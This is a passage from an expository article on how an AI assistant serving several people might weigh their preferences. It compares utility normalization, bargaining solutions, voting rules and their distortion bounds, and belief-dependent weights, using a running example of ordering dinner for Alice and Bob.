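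Normalizing the expected returns of policies avoids this. Shaping changes every policy's return from a fixed starting state by the same amount, so it affects neither the range nor the variance. This also holds if the starting state is random, because every policy faces the same mix of starting states. Carol's returns run from 0 to 9 under both descriptions and Dan's run from 1 to 10, so they get equal weight. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) scales people's rewards this way, so that each person's expected return runs from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best.

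Other researchers remove the shaping before normalizing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions, then divides the result by its size. Measuring that size requires a probability distribution over steps. Skalse and Abate describe standard forms that pick the smallest reward function among those that differ only by shaping or by how reward is divided among chance outcomes. The measure of size determines which one is smallest. Both methods would treat Carol's two descriptions alike, but someone still has to choose how much each step counts.

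Variance normalization over policies needs such a choice too. Armstrong gives every deterministic policy the same weight. This reintroduces duplicates for Carol, because two of her four policies never leave the house and differ only in what she would do in the garden. Alamdari and colleagues use a different measure for voting rules. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it is expected to take each action in each state, so Carol's two stay-at-home policies become a single point. All such points form a solid with flat faces, and the size of a set of policies is the share of the solid's volume that it occupies.

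The volume still depends on how finely a designer divides the world into states. In Armstrong's example, the menu at Bob's restaurant may be printed in blue or black ink. If the designer treats the two colors as separate states, Bob's variance falls by half here as well.

### An assistant whose abilities grow

The calculation includes only policies that the assistant could carry out, so a new ability can change people's weights even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the assistant that orders dinner gains access to Alice's computer and could delete her photographs. Losing them would be worth −3 to her, on the scale where her best and worst dishes are 1 apart, and Bob doesn't care either way. Alice's range over everything the assistant could do grows from 1 to 4. Range normalization raises λ from 1 to 4, and the assistant orders Bob's favorite. Under variance normalization, if every combination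 of a dish with deleting or keeping the photographs counts equally, λ rises from 2.24 to 7.07.

Alice's taste in food counts for less because the assistant could delete the photographs, even though it never will. Her weight would also fall if the assistant could do her a great favor. This adjustment is plainly wrong as an estimate of the true λ, because the new access doesn't change what Alice gains from a meat-free dish. It is hardly better as a fairness rule, since it lowers Alice's weight because of her influence over a matter on which nobody opposes her. A designer could fix the list of abilities at some date, but λ would then depend on the date.

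Weights also drift if the assistant keeps re-estimating the spread from new data. *MO-GRPO* mentions a 2016 method that continually rescales the targets a learning algorithm predicts. This is harmless with one reward function, but rescaling several separately changes the tradeoff between them during training. An assistant that had seen Alice and Bob choose among only six of the ten dishes would set λ to 1.73 and raise it to 2.24 after seeing the other four, although the new data contain no information about the two dishes in dispute.

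In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the estimate also depends on the agent's behavior. For each theory, the algorithm calculates the variance of the values of the available actions and averages it over the states that the current policy visits. The variances therefore depend on the policy, which in turn depends on them. The paper gives an example in which this process never converges. In a version adapted to two people, an assistant chooses between two restaurants every week. One is worth 100 to Bob and 0 to Alice, and the other is worth 0 to Bob and 100 to Alice. The assistant then chooses between two tables at the restaurant. Both people prefer the same table, but the difference in value between the tables is 20 for the person who likes the restaurant and 4 for the other.

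While the assistant goes to Bob's restaurant, his average variance is (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300 and Alice's is (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252. Alice's lower variance gives her slightly more weight, so the assistant switches to her restaurant. Her variance is then higher than Bob's, so the assistant switches back. The variances did converge in the paper's experiments. In this example, choosing each restaurant half the time would be stable, and the researchers suggest an algorithm that could learn such a mixture, though they only hypothesize that it converges. If a designer ended the cycle by freezing the variances, the assistant would switch restaurants once more and then stay there.

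## Decision rules that need no common scale

An assistant could use a rule that needs no relative scale instead of setting λ with a normalization. Several such rules exist, but each needs some other input in place of λ, and a theorem by Amartya Sen helps explain why.

### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that see only how each person ranks the options. Utilities learned from choices between lotteries contain more information than rankings, so one might expect them to remove the problem. Sen proved in 1970 that they don't, as long as nobody can compare them between people. He considered rules that turn everyone's utilities into a group ranking of three or more options. As in Arrow's theorem, the ranking must be complete and transitive whatever people's utilities are, it must respect unanimous preferences, and nobody may be a dictator. Two further conditions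 concern the utilities themselves:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- Non-comparability: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the group's ranking the same.

No rule meets all of these conditions because, as *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains, independence turns into Arrow's original condition about rankings under non-comparability. In the dinner example, suppose Bob's utility for a meat-free dish rises from 0.5 to 0.99, while his favorite is still worth 1. Multiplying his new utilities by 50 and subtracting 49 turns 0.99 back into 0.5 and leaves 1 as it was. By non-comparability, this rescaling can't affect the group's ranking. It changes Bob's utilities for other dishes, but by independence those don't affect how the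 group ranks these two. So the group must rank the two dishes as it did before, although the gap between them is now fifty times smaller on Bob's scale. Only each person's ordering of the two dishes can matter, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Adding up utilities as recorded violates non-comparability. Adding up range-normalized utilities satisfies it but violates independence, because the result depends on each person's best and worst dishes. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one set of preferences at a time and allows different weights for each set, so it doesn't conflict with Sen's.

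*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts Sen's point that the impossibility changes once some comparisons between people are available. If we can tell who is worse off, a rule can protect the worst-off person. If we can compare gains and losses, a rule can add them up. Without any comparisons, another condition has to be weakened or dropped. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that rules based on rankings have to weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with a veto. Bargaining and voting rules both do this by letting the choice between two dishes depend on a fallback, on each person's best dish, or on the rest of the ranking.

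### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can agree on an outcome, or on a lottery over outcomes, and who get a fallback if they fail to agree. His solution maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback,

(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are their utilities for the fallback. Adding a constant to Bob's utilities raises u_B and d_B equally, so his gain stays the same. Multiplying his utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten for every outcome, so the best outcome stays the same. The relative scale therefore cancels out.

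Nash showed that only this solution is efficient, treats the two people symmetrically, does not depend on the scale or offset of either person's utilities, and stays the same when the two lose options they would not have chosen. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that individual rationality, the requirement that each person gain from the agreement, can replace efficiency.

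Suppose the assistant orders Bob's favorite with probability p and a meat-free dish otherwise. Alice's expected utility is 1 − p and Bob's is 0.5 + 0.5p. If the fallback is each person's worst dish, d_A and d_B are both 0. The product is (1 − p)(0.5 + 0.5p) = 0.5(1 − p²), which is largest when p is 0, so the assistant always orders a meat-free dish. If the fallback is a dish drawn at random from the menu, d_A and d_B are both 0.5. The product is (0.5 − p) · 0.5p, which is largest when p is 1/4.

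More generally, p = d_B − d_A/2 whenever that is a possible agreement. Bob's chance of getting his favorite rises with his fallback and falls with Alice's. Suppose that without an agreement Bob would eat a dinner at home worth 0.8 to him, while Alice would have nothing to eat, which is worth 0 to her. The assistant would then order Bob's favorite 80% of the time, because Alice has no other dinner. This may accurately predict what two hard bargainers would accept, but it is a poor model of fairness. Drawing the fallback from the menu avoids this problem, but the result again depends on the choice of menu. If the kitchen added ten meat-free dishes, Alice's fallback would rise to 0.75 and Bob's chance of his favorite would fall from 1/4 to 1/8.

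In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each person the same share of their possible gain, which is the most they could gain without pushing the other below the fallback. If the fallback is each person's worst dish, both possible gains are 1. The shares are equal when 1 − p = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p is 1/3 and each person gets two thirds of their possible gain. If the fallback is a random dish, Alice's possible gain is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.25, and each gets half of theirs when p is 1/4.

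| Fallback | Chance of Bob's favorite (Nash) | Chance of Bob's favorite (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's worst dish | 0 | 1/3 |
| A random dish | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With the worst dishes as the fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes the smaller of Alice's and Bob's range-normalized utilities. So, like range normalization, it is sensitive to dishes that nobody would order. Adding a dish worth 0 to Alice and −1 to Bob would cut Bob's chance of getting his favorite from 1/3 to 1/5.

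Neither solution can account for how much each person has at stake. In the earlier case of Bob's nut allergy, the assistant would toss a coin under both solutions to choose between a mild disappointment for Alice and a medical emergency for Bob. Any rule that ignores scale has this problem unless its designer gives the assistant information about needs in some other form.

### Voting and its cost

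A voting rule uses only each person's ranking of the options, so it doesn't need utilities. But different voting rules often pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked pairs rule ignores the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, so B wins.

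Standard reward learning for language models already behaves like one of these rules, the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the learned scores rank responses as the Borda count would, by how often annotators prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. As with the Borda count, adding paraphrases of one answer can therefore change the scores of the others.

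Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so bounds on distortion need a limit on utilities. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, note that without such a limit, every deterministic rule has unlimited distortion, and with many voters the best randomized rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Researchers usually assume unit-sum utilities, which are never negative and add up to 1 for each person.

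Even then, a deterministic rule can do very badly. Suppose there are ten options and nine equal groups of people, each with a different first choice but the same second choice. If the rule picks the shared second choice, that option may be worth nothing to anyone, because people may value only their first choices. If it picks one group's first choice, that group may value every option at 0.1, while everyone else values their first and second choices at 0.5 each. The average utility is then about 0.011 for the winner and 0.46 for the shared second choice, which is 41 times as much. With m options, the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule grows in proportion to m².

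Choosing at random reduces the worst-case distortion, but Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) proved in *Optimal social choice functions* that no randomized rule can get it below order √m, where m is the number of options. For example, suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups, each with a different first choice. Any rule must give at least one of these ten first choices a probability of 0.1 or less. The group that ranks that option first may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all the options at 0.01. The option's average utility is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, compared with 0.009 for every other option. The rule achieves at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019 on average, so its distortion is at least 5.7.

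Boutilier and colleagues also proposed the harmonic rule. Half the time, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its score, where each first place counts 1, each second place 1/2, each third place 1/3 and so on. Its distortion is of order √(m log m). Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found a rule that achieves the optimal order √m. They also report that voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings under the harmonic rule, and that no other rule with this property has distortion of a lower order.

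The harmonic rule's bound has a counterpart for assistance games. Fickinger and colleagues, building on Boutilier and colleagues, prove that their procedure for eliciting people's full rankings has a distortion of at most order √(M log M) for M options. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 21 for 100 options.

An assistant can follow this procedure without knowing λ, but the guarantee is about the sum of people's utilities, so it assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. If one person's true stakes are up to K times another's, the worst case can be up to K times as bad. *Approximating optimal social choice under metric preferences* makes the related point that it is unnatural to judge a rule by total utility when people's utilities can't be compared.

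Another result by Ebadian and colleagues avoids this assumption. They measure an outcome by the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, which ranks outcomes the same way as Nash's product with a fallback of zero. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number then changes the best result and the achieved result by the same factor, so their ratio, the distortion, stays the same. They prove that a rule based only on rankings can achieve a distortion of order log m by this measure. The guarantee needs a zero point for each person but no relative scale. But it doesn't bound the total welfare lost if one person has far more at stake than the others.

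Bounds that grow with the number of options are of little use for language models, which can give an enormous number of responses. Ge and colleagues instead describe each response by d features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. If the features are known, the best randomized rule has a distortion of order √d, however many responses there are, including duplicates. This bound requires each person's weights to add up to 1. Otherwise, one person could care enough about a single feature to outweigh everyone else, and the distortion would again be unlimited.

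### The multimatum rule

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, build a common scale from the rankings of two people choosing from infinitely many options. A person's utility for an option is the share of all options that they like no more than that one. If Alice's utility for an option is 0.9, she finds it at least as good as 90% of the options, and 0.9 means the same for Bob. Their rule then chooses the option that maximizes the smaller of the two utilities.

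One of their examples could describe how spicy to make a dish, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice's ideal is 0.1, and she dislikes too mild and too spicy equally. Bob's ideal is 0.5, and he minds a dish that is too mild twice as much as one that is too spicy. Alice likes 0.375 at least as much as every level from there up to 1, which is 62.5% of the scale. Bob likes it at least as much as the levels below 0.375 and above 0.75, which also make up 62.5%. The rule therefore picks 0.375, although the midpoint between the two ideals is 0.3.

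Alice and Bob can reach this compromise without telling anyone their preferences. Alice offers Bob a set of levels to choose from. Bob either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which Alice must pick. If Alice offered a small set of levels she likes, Bob could reply with an equally small set that suits him. She does best by offering a set that covers 62.5% of the scale, in which Bob's favorite level is 0.375. If he rejected that set, he could not get Alice to pick anything he likes better. Echenique and Núñez prove that when each person would prefer some small change from the compromise, the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromises their rule recommends.

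The scale depends on how we measure a share of the options. Counting levels below 0.3 twice as heavily as those between 0.3 and 0.9 would make 0.3 the compromise. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make any efficient outcome the compromise, as long as neither person gets exactly what they want most. They present the rule as a pragmatic proposal and say it does not solve the ethical problem of comparing people. Whoever chooses the measure has about as much power as someone who chooses λ, but others may find it harder to see how that power was used.

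### Choosing weights openly

A designer could instead state the weights openly and defend them. Using weights need not rule out any Pareto-efficient policy, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) assumes that an assistant can pick between policies at random before it starts. The expected utilities it can achieve then form a convex set, which has no dents in its boundary, so every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities.

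The converse holds if all the weights are positive, because anything that helps one person without harming anyone else raises the sum. Critch's lemma also allows weights of zero, and then the converse can fail. If an assistant gives Bob no weight and Alice is indifferent between two dishes, the assistant has no reason to choose the one Bob prefers.

Choosing weights is thus a way of choosing among efficient outcomes, and discussing the outcomes themselves may be easier. In the dinner example, the lotteries that the bargaining solutions recommend are optimal only when λ is exactly 2, and then every other mixture of the two dishes is equally good. If Alice and Bob think a 1/4 chance of Bob's favorite is fair, they should agree on that chance directly, because no value of λ would make it the only optimal choice.

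In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI systems that affect many people. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The system's possible effects then form a convex set, over which a designer can maximize a sum of people's utilities with stated weights. The designer can also limit how much harm any person or group may suffer. For example, suppose Alice and Bob must each do at least as well as with a random dish. If λ is above 2, the assistant can order Bob's favorite at most half the time, because Alice's expected utility can't fall below 0.5. This limit doesn't require a comparison between Alice and Bob, although maximizing the sum within it still does.

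Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives them what they want most. The result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, and nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be picked, each gets their way half the time. But random dictatorship can rule out a good compromise. In the earlier case of two people with a shared second choice worth 0.49 to each, it gives each of them only 0.255 on average.

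### Weights that change with the evidence

If the principals disagree about facts as well as values, fixed weights may not be efficient. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake, even though neither cares about its color.

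To see what this means for the weights, let P_A(o) and P_B(o) be the probabilities that Alice and Bob assigned to what the robot observes. Before the robot looks, the weighted sum of their expected utilities has a separate part for each possible observation o:

w_A · P_A(o) · u_A + w_B · P_B(o) · u_B.

An efficient policy maximizes each part, so after the observation it acts as if λ had been multiplied by P_B(o)/P_A(o). If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, compared with 9 × 20 + 20 = 200 for splitting it. Critch and Russell prove that the same applies to longer tasks, where the robot also uses each person's beliefs to predict how well an action would serve that person. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which agrees with Harsanyi's theorem. Desai, Critch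 and Russell later built a simple agent that works this way and studied its behavior in a small environment (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018).

The result determines how the weights change but not their starting values. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on λ = 1.5, and the observations are then twice as likely under Bob's beliefs as under Alice's. λ rises to 3 because Bob predicted better, and the assistant orders his favorite without having learned anything about how much he enjoys his dinner.

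The arrangement also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell recognize that a principal who loses such a bet may no longer want to keep the agreement. The arrangement also raises a fairness problem, because someone with little education or poor access to news may predict badly and lose influence over matters unrelated to those predictions. Even if they accepted the terms because they expected to win, that seems a weak reason to neglect them later.

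### Partial comparisons

Sen also proposed a middle way between exact comparisons of utility and none. Pivato recounts Sen's question of whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with anyone's suffering. Suppose a million Romans each lost as much on their own scale as Nero gained on his. The fire would have been good overall only if one unit of Nero's utility were worth more than a million times the average Roman's unit.

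Sen's method starts with a set of admissible weights, one for every relative scale that we can't reasonably rule out. One option ranks above another if it has a higher weighted total under all the admissible weights. If the order depends on which weights are used, the method leaves the two options unranked. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it can settle conflicts that the Pareto principle leaves open. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

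In the dinner example, the totals are linear in λ, so we only need to check the ends of each interval.

| λ | Total for a meat-free dish | Total for Bob's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

If λ lies in [0.5, 1.5], a meat-free dish has the higher total for every value in that range, so only the meat-free dishes remain. The assistant can order one of them without knowing λ more exactly. If λ lies in [1, 4], both a meat-free dish and Bob's favorite remain. The method still rules out the other four meat dishes, but Alice and Bob would already agree to rule those out.

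The interval can come from evidence, as it did earlier when limits on how much two people's choice precision differs gave a range for λ. But someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable, and this choice matters most near a threshold. For example, extending the upper end of the first interval from 1.5 to 2.1 would bring Bob's favorite back into consideration.

When two dishes remain, the assistant needs another way to choose. It could minimize the largest loss it might cause, but its choice would depend on the unit used to measure loss. For λ in [1, 4], wrongly ordering a meat-free dish could lose up to 1 in Alice's units, and wrongly ordering Bob's favorite could lose up to 0.5, so the assistant would order Bob's favorite. In Bob's units, the same losses are at most 0.25 and 0.5, respectively, so it would order a meat-free dish.

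The assistant could also choose freely among the survivors each time, but a series of such choices can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one decision lowers Alice's utility by 1 and raises Bob's by 0.3, which increases the total if λ is 4. A later decision raises Alice's utility by 0.95 and lowers Bob's by 0.9, which increases the total if λ is 1. Each decision is acceptable for some λ in [1, 4], but over the two decisions Alice loses 0.05 and Bob loses 0.6. Keeping a single λ for every decision avoids this, as it does for rules that normalize each menu separately.
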